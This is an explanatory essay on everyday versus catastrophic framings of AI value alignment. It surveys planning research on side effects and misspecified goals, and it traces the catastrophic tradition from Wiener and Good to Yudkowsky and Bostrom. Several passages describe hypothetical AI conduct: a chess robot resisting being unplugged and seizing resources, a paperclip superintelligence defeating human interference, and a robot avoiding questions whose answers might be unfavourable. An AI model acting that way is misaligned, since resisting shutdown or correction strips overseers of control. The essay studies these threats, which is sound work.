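# Everyday and catastrophic framings of value alignment, and how they shaped research

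## What are the everyday and catastrophic framings of value alignment?

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system's behaviour serve what the people concerned want, including what they left unsaid. It arises because people can't convey their wishes to a machine directly. They write an instruction, a goal or a formula for the system to pursue, and what they write may differ from what they want. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, describe the task as ensuring that an agent pursuing its specified objective also satisfies the user's "true underlying objective".

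Researchers have presented value alignment in two ways. In the everyday framing, for example, a household robot makes tea from poor leaves, and its owner complains and asks again. In the catastrophic framing, a very capable system pursues a slightly wrong objective and ends human control or human life.

The two framings share some terms. A reward function assigns each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as large as possible. A cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed, so the agent tries to make the number as small as possible. A misspecified objective is a stated goal or reward that leaves out or distorts something the user cares about. A side effect is a change an agent makes to the world that its task did not require and the user may not want. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that breaking eggs to make an omelette is not a side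 effect, because the task requires it.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observe in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to all the others. An agent that optimises it may cause a major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task.

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world in which people survive under permanent subjection would qualify, but a terrible war from which humanity eventually recovers would not.

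De Vreese and Lecheler warn in *Framing Theory* that communication scholars have never agreed on one definition of framing. Robert Entman's definition, quoted in *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, is a good start. He defines framing as picking out certain features of a situation and making them "more salient", in a way that promotes a particular account of the problem, its cause and its remedy. For value alignment, the relevant choices are which example, stakes and time horizon to emphasize.

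### The vase, with and without a second try

The standard everyday example comes from Amodei and colleagues, whose fictional office-cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Suppose the owner tells the robot only to minimise the time it takes. The route past the vase takes 5 minutes and has a 10% chance of breaking it, while the detour takes 7 minutes. The robot goes past the vase because that route is faster and its instructions don't account for the risk of breakage.

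If the owner values the vase at 60 minutes of her time, the expected loss from the short route is 5 + 0.10 × 60 = 11 minutes, compared with 7 for the detour. The robot chose the worse route even though its arithmetic was correct, and a more capable robot with the same objective would choose it too, because the objective doesn't include the vase's value. If the vase were worth less than 20 minutes to her, the short route would be better, and she might never discover that her instruction was incomplete.

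When she does discover it, she can repair it with little loss. Say the robot makes one trip a day and she adds a 60-minute penalty after the first breakage. The first breakage takes ten trips on average, and each trip is 4 minutes worse than the detour in expectation, so she loses about 40 minutes altogether from her omission. Amodei and colleagues worry that a room contains many kinds of "vase", such as electrical sockets and walls, and that she may not be able to list them all. But she can at least add each one as she finds it.

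Now keep the routes, the minutes and the 10%, and change what the short route endangers. An accident costs the owner everything, including any chance to reprogram the robot. The robot behaves exactly as before. Her position is very different:

- The first accident no longer teaches her anything she can use, so the penalty has to be in the objective before the first trip.
- Good days stop making up for bad ones. Her chance of getting through *n* trips is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times, which is 35% for ten trips and about half a percent for fifty.
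- Very small probabilities start to matter. The short route saves 2 minutes, so it is worth taking only if the probability of an accident times the loss comes to less than 2 minutes. For the 60-minute vase that means a probability below 3.3%. If the loss is forty years of life, or about 21 million minutes, it means a probability below roughly one in ten million.

I think that last change explains much of the disagreement over catastrophic examples, as it would for any argument of this form. The owner knows what her vase is worth, but nobody has measured a one-in-ten-million chance.

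Having no second try also changes which methods work. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner whose payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. They prove that, in general, any such learner either constantly consults a mentor or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which without trying one. They note that nearly all of learning theory treats every error as recoverable.

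Their solution is to let the agent ask a mentor for help. The robot, for example, would ask its owner before first entering an unfamiliar corridor. If what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, and the mentor's behavior is learnable, the agent can eventually perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. But this guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it helps little when the mentor can't tell the safe corridor from the fatal one.

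### Five differences that need not go together

The second vase story differs from the first in several ways. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) divided a related distinction, between "near-term" and "long-term" AI issues, into four dimensions that are each a matter of degree: the capabilities of the systems, how far off the impacts are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. For value alignment, five differences matter most.

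The obvious difference between the two framings is their stakes. Bostrom classifies risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (whether those people can recover). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, while an existential risk is global and terminal.

In these examples, higher stakes often come with more capable systems, but they don't have to. A crude automatic system in charge of missiles could do enormous damage, and a highly capable assistant can make a small mistake, such as booking the wrong train.

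Time horizon is another separate dimension. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. If so, an ordinary system would have a long-term effect.

The two framings also differ in whether people can correct errors. A broken vase is irreversible in one sense, but the owner can still change the robot. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests a similar case in a small grid world, where an agent loses points, on a score not included in its reward, for pushing a box into a corner from which it can't be retrieved. In the catastrophic framing, people also lose the ability to change the system. Plaut and colleagues' example of a self-driving car falls in between. Driving well afterwards cannot make up for a crash, which may have killed the passenger, but the manufacturer can still fix the next car.

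The last difference is whose wishes count. The vase has one owner, and only her wishes count. Real systems have developers, users and bystanders, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) allows "alignment" to refer to the intentions of any of them, or of society as a whole. These intentions can conflict. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that a system aligned with its developer may refuse its user's instructions.

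Catastrophic examples tend to hide such conflicts, because almost everyone objects to extinction. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, makes this point with a question US Vice President Kamala Harris asked in connection with the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain: when an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes, is that not existential for her?

Plenty of work falls between the everyday and catastrophic framings. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats a robot that breaks equipment, a recommender that radicalises its users and a future system that transforms the world for the worse as instances of the same problem.

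### Wiener's bottles and Wiener's war

Both framings were already present in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a short essay that Norbert Wiener adapted from a lecture he had given the previous December. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He began with a modest example of machines that learned to play checkers and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play.

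Wiener's everyday example was a bottle factory. Its owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His catastrophic example was a learning machine that controls the button in a nuclear war. Its makers can't train it on real wars, because humanity would probably be "already wiped out" by the time it had enough experience, so they train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country doesn't survive.

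Wiener gave both cases the same diagnosis. When a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable for people to interfere once they have started it, they need to make certain beforehand that its purpose is the one "which we really desire". He was worried about bad objectives combined with lost opportunities to intervene, which is very nearly the difference between the two vase stories.

Later writers have associated Wiener with both the everyday and the catastrophic framings. Mechergui and Sreedharan, who use a tea-making robot as an example, cite him as an early student of misspecified objectives. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, remarks on how strongly his themes overlap with the forum's discussions of existential risk from AI. Wang places him at the root of the existential tradition and reads him as suggesting that capable machines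 may question human control and seek to reverse it. Wiener did fear the "dominance of the machine", but his argument doesn't require machines to rebel. The factory and war machine in his examples do what their makers told them to do, faster than their makers can follow.

### Who has used these framings

Four research communities have worked on value alignment. Planning researchers build systems that search for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. They typically treat the problem as one of incomplete goals, like the request for tea that doesn't specify the quality of the leaves.

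Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) study how people and robots communicate and work together. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which is close to their concerns, describes a designer who doesn't think of lava when she writes her robot's reward. The robot does better if it treats that reward as evidence of what she wanted.

Amodei and colleagues addressed machine learning researchers, who build systems that learn from data or reward, and presented accidents as practical problems with the field's current techniques.

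The existential safety community consists of researchers and funders whose main concern is existential risk from AI. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the community's ideas to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

Alongside these four stands the AI ethics community, whose main concerns are fairness, accountability and the present social harms of AI.

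### Why it is hard to show that a framing caused anything

Planning researchers study incomplete goals and use everyday examples such as tea, while existential safety researchers study how to keep control of powerful systems and write about extinction. The research problems could easily have shaped the choice of examples, rather than the other way around.

A researcher's method can determine which examples they use. Mechergui and Sreedharan work in deterministic planning, where a state is a list of true-or-false facts and a goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. They therefore define a goal as misaligned if some sequence of actions achieves the goal the user specified without achieving the one the user really has. This method can handle a fact like "made with good leaves", but not a 10% chance of a breakage. They acknowledge that researchers usually study value alignment where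 its failure could be catastrophic, but their own example is about tea.

A researcher's beliefs can influence both the examples they use and the topics they study. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that research priorities rest on prior views about the pace of AI progress, whether anyone can usefully work on distant problems, and what people owe to future generations. A researcher who expects rapid progress may use catastrophic examples and also decide to study advanced systems. Catastrophic examples and research on advanced systems would then appear together even if the examples had not influenced anyone's choice of topic.

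Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of opinion, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Reading the arguments may cause concern, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to read them. The survey can't establish which, particularly because only about 10% of those invited replied and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship.

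Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news story about AI, and asked for their opinions before and after. Random assignment is the right way to separate a text's effect from its readers' prior beliefs. However, the experiment measured opinions minutes after reading, so it does not show how a text influences a research programme, which takes years.

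Money may be another factor. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a set of expert interviews, one complaint about a venue meant for both communities was that "the safety groups have money and presence". When funders favour work on extreme risks, applicants have a reason to describe their work in those terms, even if they wouldn't otherwise.

Better evidence would come from a case where the framing changed while methods, beliefs and funding stayed the same, or from researchers who explained their choice at the time. Amodei and colleagues did explain theirs. Public discussion of accidents had focused on superintelligent agents with misspecified objectives, and they thought such scenarios were unnecessary and liable to produce imprecise speculation. They also expected the problems on their list to grow more important as AI advanced. They used the office robot as a concrete illustration of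 problems they considered ready for experiments. Their explanation is good evidence of why they set the extreme scenarios aside, but it doesn't show whether other researchers would have taken up the same problems without the everyday framing.

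## How have planning researchers handled requests that leave things unsaid?

Planning researchers took up the problem two decades before Amodei and colleagues wrote about the office robot and its vase. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. They also imagined a "softbot", a software agent that does chores on a computer. Its user tells it to bring disk use below 90%, and it succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had copied to tape.

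The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, which in his stories ranks above obedience to orders. Weld and Etzioni conceded that their scenarios were less dramatic. They worried that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone had a credible way of making them safe. They used the standard planning methods of the day because nothing like Asimov's robot brains existed.

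### Standing orders for a softbot

Their remedy was to give the agent standing orders that apply to every task. They chose these over a utility function, which scores every possible outcome, because the agent would then have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case examine every possible plan. Standing orders are less expressive, but a planner can check them with little computation as it builds a plan.

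The stricter kind of order is called "dont-disturb". For the disk, the user might write:

dont-disturb(*f* is on tape, or *f* is still a file)

Here *f* stands for any file. To define this exactly, let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the agent's *j*-th action. Let C be the condition, and Cθ the condition with a particular thing filled in, such as the file paper.tex for *f*. A plan of *n* actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every θ:

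if Cθ is true in W₀, then Cθ is true in Wⱼ.

Because of the "if", an agent told to keep someone's files private must not expose any more of them, but it needn't lock the ones that were already readable. The "if" also means that these orders can never contradict one another, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

The milder kind, "restore", applies only when the agent has finished. For every θ:

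if Cθ is true in W₀, then either Cθ is true in Wₙ or the user's goal requires Cθ to be false.

This covers hanging up phones, closing drawers and recompressing files that the agent had to uncompress along the way.

Weld and Etzioni reserved dont-disturb orders for conditions so hazardous that the agent should never cause them. These orders override the user's goal, so the agent should refuse a request to free disk space if the only way to do it is to delete valuable files. A restore order, by contrast, gives way to the user's goal. If the agent can carry out a command only by leaving a file uncompressed, it should do so, because the user's general liking for tidiness matters less than what she has just asked for.

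Suppose the planner is evaluating whether to delete paper.tex. It compares each effect of the deletion with each standing order and finds a threat, because once paper.tex is no longer a file, the order holds only if paper.tex is on tape, and it isn't. The planner then has four possible repairs.

- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true before the agent started, the agent has disturbed nothing. That doesn't help here, because paper.tex existed at the start.
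- **Confront.** Some actions have a given effect only under a certain condition, and the planner can make sure that the condition is false. The delete command removes the file unconditionally, so this fails too.
- **Evade.** The planner can satisfy the order in another way. It adds a step that copies paper.tex to tape, and the deletion becomes safe.
- **Refuse.** If there is no tape, the planner drops the deletion and looks for another way to free space.

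The test takes time proportional to the number of effects the action has times the number of terms in the order. With three effects and two terms, it makes about six comparisons. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Ruling out bad actions leaves fewer plans to consider, but the planner may have to search much deeper to find a safe one and may never stop.

Like classical planning, all of this assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world while the agent works, and that every action has exactly the effects given in its description. For example, the softbot has to know which files are on tape, and nobody may erase the tape while it works. Weld and Etzioni called weakening these assumptions the most important question they had left open.

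A second limitation is that the user still has to think of each prohibition and write it once, though dont-disturb saves her from repeating it with every request. A softbot with a rule about unarchived files could still free disk space by cancelling a colleague's half-finished download. Later planners need less computation to follow such rules, but the rules are no easier to think of. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022), for example, describes a planner that learns during its search which states lead unavoidably to a forbidden condition.

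### Asking about the carpet

An alternative is for the robot to ask the user, but asking about everything would burden them. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee, and Singh worked out which questions are worth asking. They modeled the problem as a Markov decision process, in which actions can have uncertain outcomes and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time.

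In one example from planning research, a robot has to cross an office and turn off a switch. It sorts the features of the office into those it may change, those it must not change and those it doesn't know about, and it leaves the unknown ones alone until the user gives permission. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes involve opening a door, and some also involve moving a box that may hold something fragile. The robot first works out which answers could affect its route. It doesn't need to ask about one box and one door, because the best route never touches them, whatever the user says about the other features.

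Now suppose the robot may ask about only one feature. Using invented times, say a certainly safe route takes 15 minutes, the carpet route 4 and the door route 9. If the robot asks about the door, the worst case is that the user forbids it but wouldn't have minded the carpet, which wastes 11 minutes. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that she forbids it but wouldn't have minded the door, which wastes 6. The robot therefore asks about the carpet. Choosing the question whose worst case wastes the least time is called minimax regret.

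Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets. Its questions matched those found by an exhaustive search, and it took less time. Its lead over a simpler greedy method was largest when all ten carpets mattered and the robot could ask about four. No human users took part. In a sequel, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the robot starts without knowing a safe route and asks questions until it finds one or proves that none exists.

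A robot of this kind will walk for 15 minutes to spare a carpet that its owner may not care about. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) puts the task first. Its robot pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug on the way. The robot learns from human feedback which actions do damage, then avoids them only within a "slack", the amount of performance the user is willing to give up. The user may prefer a dirty rug if going around it takes ten times as long.

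This reverses the priority that Weld and Etzioni gave to dont-disturb, because Saisubramanian and colleagues consider only side effects that are "undesirable, but not catastrophic or prohibitive". That restriction makes sense for rugs, but they also assume that the robot doesn't know about its side effects in advance and that people discover them after deployment. It's hard to see how anyone could be confident that an effect is mild before knowing what it is.

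Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, surveyed users recruited online about whether they would tolerate mild side effects. They analysed 180 valid responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car. For the robot, 77% of respondents would tolerate water sprayed on the wall while it cleaned the floor. For the car, 88% would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57% would tolerate hard braking at stop signs.

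Many survey respondents were also willing to change their surroundings to suit the machine. About 74% would put up a protective sheet for the household robot, and 64% of those would pay $10 for it, or just under half of all respondents. About a third said their trust might suffer if the problem continued. These answers are about imagined robots, and people may feel differently about a wall that is wet every day.

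Changing the room worked well in simulation. After watching at most five of the robot's trips, the simulated user could choose a change, such as covering the rug, that prevented the damage without altering the robot's route. This solution suits a home because the user doesn't need to understand the robot's software, but she does need to foresee the problem or survive its first occurrence.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets the agent choose what kind of feedback to request, based on how much it expects to learn from each.

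### The beaver, the raccoon and the oil

The research described so far dealt only with the user's wishes. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues proposed judging a plan by what it stops others from doing. A plan has a "goal side effect" on another agent if that agent could have reached some goal before the plan was carried out but can't afterwards.

In the main example, a robot truck leaks oil onto every square it crosses on its way to a factory, and animals can't cross the oil. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. The truck can also clean up to three squares, and a plan that uses this ability well blocks only one goal.

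The experiments included a simpler method that only minimises how many facts about the world the plan changes. In the truck problem, this cut unrequested changes from 17 to 13 but left all three goals blocked. In one floor-tiling problem, it cut the changes from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Minimising changes is evidently a poor substitute for minimising harm. Protecting goals directly was slower, taking 38 seconds for the truck problem compared with half a second for ordinary planning.

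Klassen and colleagues called incomplete objectives an overlooked topic in classical planning, 28 years after the softbot. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) offered an explanation in a companion paper, *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*. People have usually built planning models by hand, writing the model and the goal together, so the model contains only facts that bear on the goal. A planner with no symbol for vases can't predict that it will break one. The field's standard test problems also assume that the stated goal is complete.

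They expected this to change as systems learn their models from data. The person setting the goal may then not know which facts the model contains, or how a word like "small" is defined in it. She may also expect the system to fill in the gaps with common sense, as another person would.

### The tea and the ladder

Mechergui and Sreedharan's goal alignment, introduced earlier with the example of a tea-making robot, assumes that the user doesn't fully know how the robot will behave. Most work on value alignment, including robotics researchers' assistance games, focused on the difficulty of writing down or inferring a reward function. Mechergui and Sreedharan removed that difficulty by letting the user state a simple goal. They argued that she would still misstate it, because she words it based on what she expects the robot to do.

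The user asks for tea. She wants good leaves, but the nearest ones, at the bottom of the cupboard, are poor. She also offers a plan in which the robot fetches the ladder, puts it next to the cupboard, climbs it, takes the good leaves and makes the tea. She doesn't know that this robot can't climb ladders.

Her stated goal, "tea is made", is misaligned under their definition because tea from the poor leaves would satisfy it. Whether a goal is aligned depends on what the robot can do, so the same goal might be adequate if the cupboard held only good leaves. A single bad plan makes the goal misaligned, even if the robot would never choose that plan.

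The robot can't follow her instructions, but it can still learn from them. Mechergui and Sreedharan have it simulate her plan in the world as she understands it, where robots can climb ladders. The simulation ends with the tea made, good leaves used, the ladder beside the cupboard and the ladder climbed. Since she believed her plan would give her what she wanted, her real goal must include at least the tea and at most everything on that list.

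To judge which items she meant, the robot asks how well each one would explain the trouble she went to. It adds one item to the stated goal, finds the cheapest plan in her picture of the world, and compares its cost with the cost of the plan she gave. The weight for an item is e to the power −β × (the difference in cost), where β expresses how rational she is. Her plan has five steps. Suppose that making tea from the nearest leaves takes two, and set β to 1, as Mechergui and Sreedharan did in their experiments. The weights then come out as follows:

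| Item | Cheapest plan that includes it | Difference from her plan | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good leaves used | 5 steps | 0 | 1 |
| Ladder climbed | 5 steps | 0 | 1 |
| Ladder beside the cupboard | 4 steps | 1 | 0.37 |
| Tea made with water | 2 steps | 3 | 0.05 |

The robot can tell that tea alone doesn't explain the ladder, but not whether she cares about the leaves or the climbing, so it has to ask.

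The last row shows that what people take for granted gets the lowest weight. She certainly wants water in her tea, but every plan includes water, so wanting it doesn't explain her choice of plan. Mechergui and Sreedharan knew she would never think to mention water, so they rejected open questions like "Is that all you need?" Their robot asks about one item at a time, such as whether she would mind if the tea were made without water.

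The weights affect only the order of the questions. The robot stops asking and returns a plan as soon as it can achieve everything she has confirmed together with everything it hasn't yet asked about. It gives up if she insists on something, or a combination of things, that it can't achieve. In the tea case, it needs only one answer: once she says she doesn't care about the climbing, it can deliver everything else on the list, including the water. It will also leave an unused ladder beside the cupboard, because she expected to find one there.

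Over ten runs, the tea robot nevertheless asked an average of 4.2 questions and as many as eight, so it often did not ask the decisive question first. The main experiment used 25 standard planning problems from five domains, such as deliveries and lifts. In 13 of them, the robot asked nothing because it could achieve every item on the list. The savings varied in the other problems. The robot asked about an average of 29 of the 55 items in one problem about a planetary rover, and 6.4 of the 7 items in another about stacking blocks.

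These results depend on two conditions that wouldn't hold in a real kitchen. First, the robot knows exactly what the user believes about it. If it were wrong about her beliefs, her real goal could include something missing from the list, and the robot might serve the wrong tea without asking. Second, the test made goals incomplete by deleting a fact at random, although the paper's central claim is that people leave things out because of what they believe. The test therefore shows whether the algorithm can recover missing facts, but not whether people omit the facts that the theory predicts they will.

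### Two switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, applied the idea to reward functions. They start with the user's expectations, such as "the robot never enters this state" or "the robot reaches that one". The user chooses a reward that would produce this behaviour if the world worked as she believes. The reward is misspecified if, in the real world, at least one of the robot's best policies (rules for choosing an action in each state) breaks at least one of her expectations.

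Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The user mistakes the unsafe switch for the safe one, so any reward she would accept makes the robot press it and end up in the unsafe state. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward, which is a problem for methods such as inverse reward design that try to find one.

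The example works because the robot earns a reward for pressing a switch and nothing for where it ends up. If the user could reward the safe end state, she would get what she wanted despite her confusion. So the theorem shows that a shared reward can fail to exist, but not how often this happens.

Their algorithm considers the policies that would be best if the world were as the user believes it to be. States that none of these policies visit may be ones she wants the robot to avoid, and states that all of them visit may be goals. The robot then looks for a policy it can actually carry out that avoids the first group and reaches the second, and asks her about particular states when it can't find one.

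On five kinds of grid world, it needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the grid, and took less than five minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design took under a second but broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The method of Zhang and colleagues solved nothing within 30 minutes, but the test was hard for that method because the experiment treated every feature as unknown. As before, the program that answered the questions had access to the truth, and the robot had a correct model of the user's mistakes.

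*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) continues this line of work by looking for unstated goals among "bottleneck" states, which the user believes every route to the stated goal must pass through. A user has no reason to request something she thinks is inevitable. If the robot knows a route that avoids such a state, it has good reason to ask whether she wants that state.

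### What the small worlds leave out

Some of this work's precision comes from its planning methods rather than from the everyday framing. The proof for the two-switch problem would be the same whether the "unsafe" end state were a spilled drink or a nuclear meltdown. Klassen and colleagues introduce their study with both the broken vase and Stuart Russell's example of a robot that kills everyone between it and the coffee, but the case they then study involves a truck and a beaver. The frightening example gave a reason to care about side effects, but the model doesn't depend on it.

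With everyday tasks, researchers have the advantage of knowing what the user expected. Anyone can list what a person assumes when she asks for tea, so researchers can write down her beliefs and compare them with the robot's. This would be much harder if she were instructing a system far more capable than any she had met.

The models also leave out any struggle over control. In classical planning only the agent changes the world, so no user can try to switch it off and it has nothing to gain from preventing a shutdown. Amodei and colleagues had warned that an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state would resist changes from every other source, including other agents. Klassen and colleagues quote the warning and observe that this problem barely arises in classical planning, where nobody else acts. It could be quite serious in a real kitchen, where the robot might resist a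 person's attempts to correct it.

The methods that ask questions have a similar gap. They assume that the user's answers are always true and that the robot always accepts them. They don't address the possibility that the robot will avoid a question because the answer might be unfavorable. In slides for a talk on side effects, Krakovna (2019), who had developed one such method herself, asked how well "if at all" any of them would work for artificial general intelligence (a system with broad human-level abilities). Experiments with carpets and rugs can't show whether they would work for such a system.

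Disagreement among people gets only slightly more attention. Klassen and colleagues let the planner weight each agent's goals, so a designer could decide that the raccoon's fountain matters more than the beaver's wood. They don't say who should set the weights, but they acknowledge that a planner able to protect other agents' options could equally well be used to restrict them.

Weld and Etzioni handle disagreements more crudely, through standing orders. Because dont-disturb orders can never conflict, an agent can accept them from any number of people. But if everyone who shares a full disk forbids the deletion of their own files, and there is no tape for backups, the softbot can obey them all only by leaving the disk full.

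## Which research problems came from imagining a catastrophe?

Other writers began by imagining a machine that could stop people from switching it off, which nobody tries to do in the planning experiments.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good expected this to produce an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

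I. J. Good was hopeful, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Alan Turing had been gloomier. In 1951 he said that people should at some stage expect the machines "to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

### Getting it right the first time

Eliezer Yudkowsky turned docility, which Good had mentioned only as a proviso, into a research subject. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit people and don't harm them, by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans.

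That definition covers both a system that runs a city's traffic and a superintelligence, meaning a system that vastly outperforms people in almost every field. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to design for the superintelligence, just as a bridge engineer plans for more and heavier trucks than anyone expects. He also wanted them to assume that the first version must not make a single unrecoverable error.

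Yudkowsky also argued that, because a few million lives would depend on a traffic system and billions on a superintelligence, a 0.1% chance of the superintelligence should matter as much as the certainty of the traffic system. With the six billion people then alive, 0.1% comes to six million. He drew only a qualitative lesson from this, which was wise because nobody had measured the 0.1%. If the chance were 0.0001%, the figure would be six thousand and the traffic system would matter far more.

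The bridge comparison has a weakness too. A bridge that carries tanks will also carry a minivan, but a safety method that works for superintelligence might not work for a traffic system. A method that worked only for superintelligence would have been no use to engineers in 2001, who could build traffic systems but not superintelligence.

Yudkowsky did not trust lists of prohibitions, which is roughly what Weld and Etzioni had given their softbot. He expected programmers to make mistakes about what is good, so he wanted a system that would look for and correct them. Three years later he argued more sharply that if human psychology contains hundreds of drives and the designers write down ten principles, a powerful system will disregard everything they left out.

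### How paperclips become a disaster

The best-known catastrophic example starts with the mundane task of making paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that has this as its top goal because a well-meaning team of programmers made a mistake in designing its goals. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky had already discussed a similar story in 2001, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and it converts the solar system into a computer.

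Writers still disagree about which failure the paperclip story was meant to illustrate. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, on the website of CSER, a Cambridge research centre, presents it as a story about a harmless goal and bad programming. According to LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, Yudkowsky has since said he meant a failure in which people give the system one goal but its internal processes produce a different one that looks arbitrary to them. Bostrom's 2003 wording fits the bad-programming version better. The difference matters to researchers because a more careful instruction might prevent the first failure but not the second.

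The paperclip disaster depends on premises beyond a bad instruction. The instruction alone would produce too many paperclips, much as Wiener's factory owner ended up with too many bottles.

The imagined catastrophe depends partly on the AI being very capable. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might have no rival and might emerge within days of a system with roughly human-level ability. It could then defeat any attempt to interfere with its goal.

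The goal must also stay fixed. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a brilliant machine could still pursue a goal as silly as making paperclips. The thesis concerns only what is possible, as Bostrom said in a footnote, and some critics complained that other people presented possible disasters as likely ones.

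The machine also has no reason to change its goal later. It would evaluate the change by its current goal, and a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that systems with harmless goals can still cause harm, because very different goals call for the same subgoals. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a ten-minute talk on the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so a sufficiently powerful one will resist being unplugged. It will also protect its goal from alteration, try to improve itself, and acquire computers and energy, with no particular concern for whom it hurts.

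Bostrom called this "instrumental convergence" and avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people don't have a drive to file their tax returns, even though filing them helps with most of what they want. He also listed exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goal to make a promise believable if others can inspect its goals and won't deal with it otherwise.

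The last premise, that people get no second try, largely follows from the others. If the system can defeat interference and has reason to, its makers can't correct their mistake after they notice it. If the machine in the paperclip story were weaker, or didn't resist correction, someone would switch it off.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined these premises into one argument. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's reasoning, Bostrom concludes that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. The book brought the argument to a much wider audience, including academic reviewers such as Brundage, who discussed it in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015).

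### Fred's diamond

If a superintelligence will keep whatever goal it starts with, someone has to decide what that goal should be. To approach this question, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, used the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known.

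Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". Under his proposal, it would act only where people's improved wishes agree.

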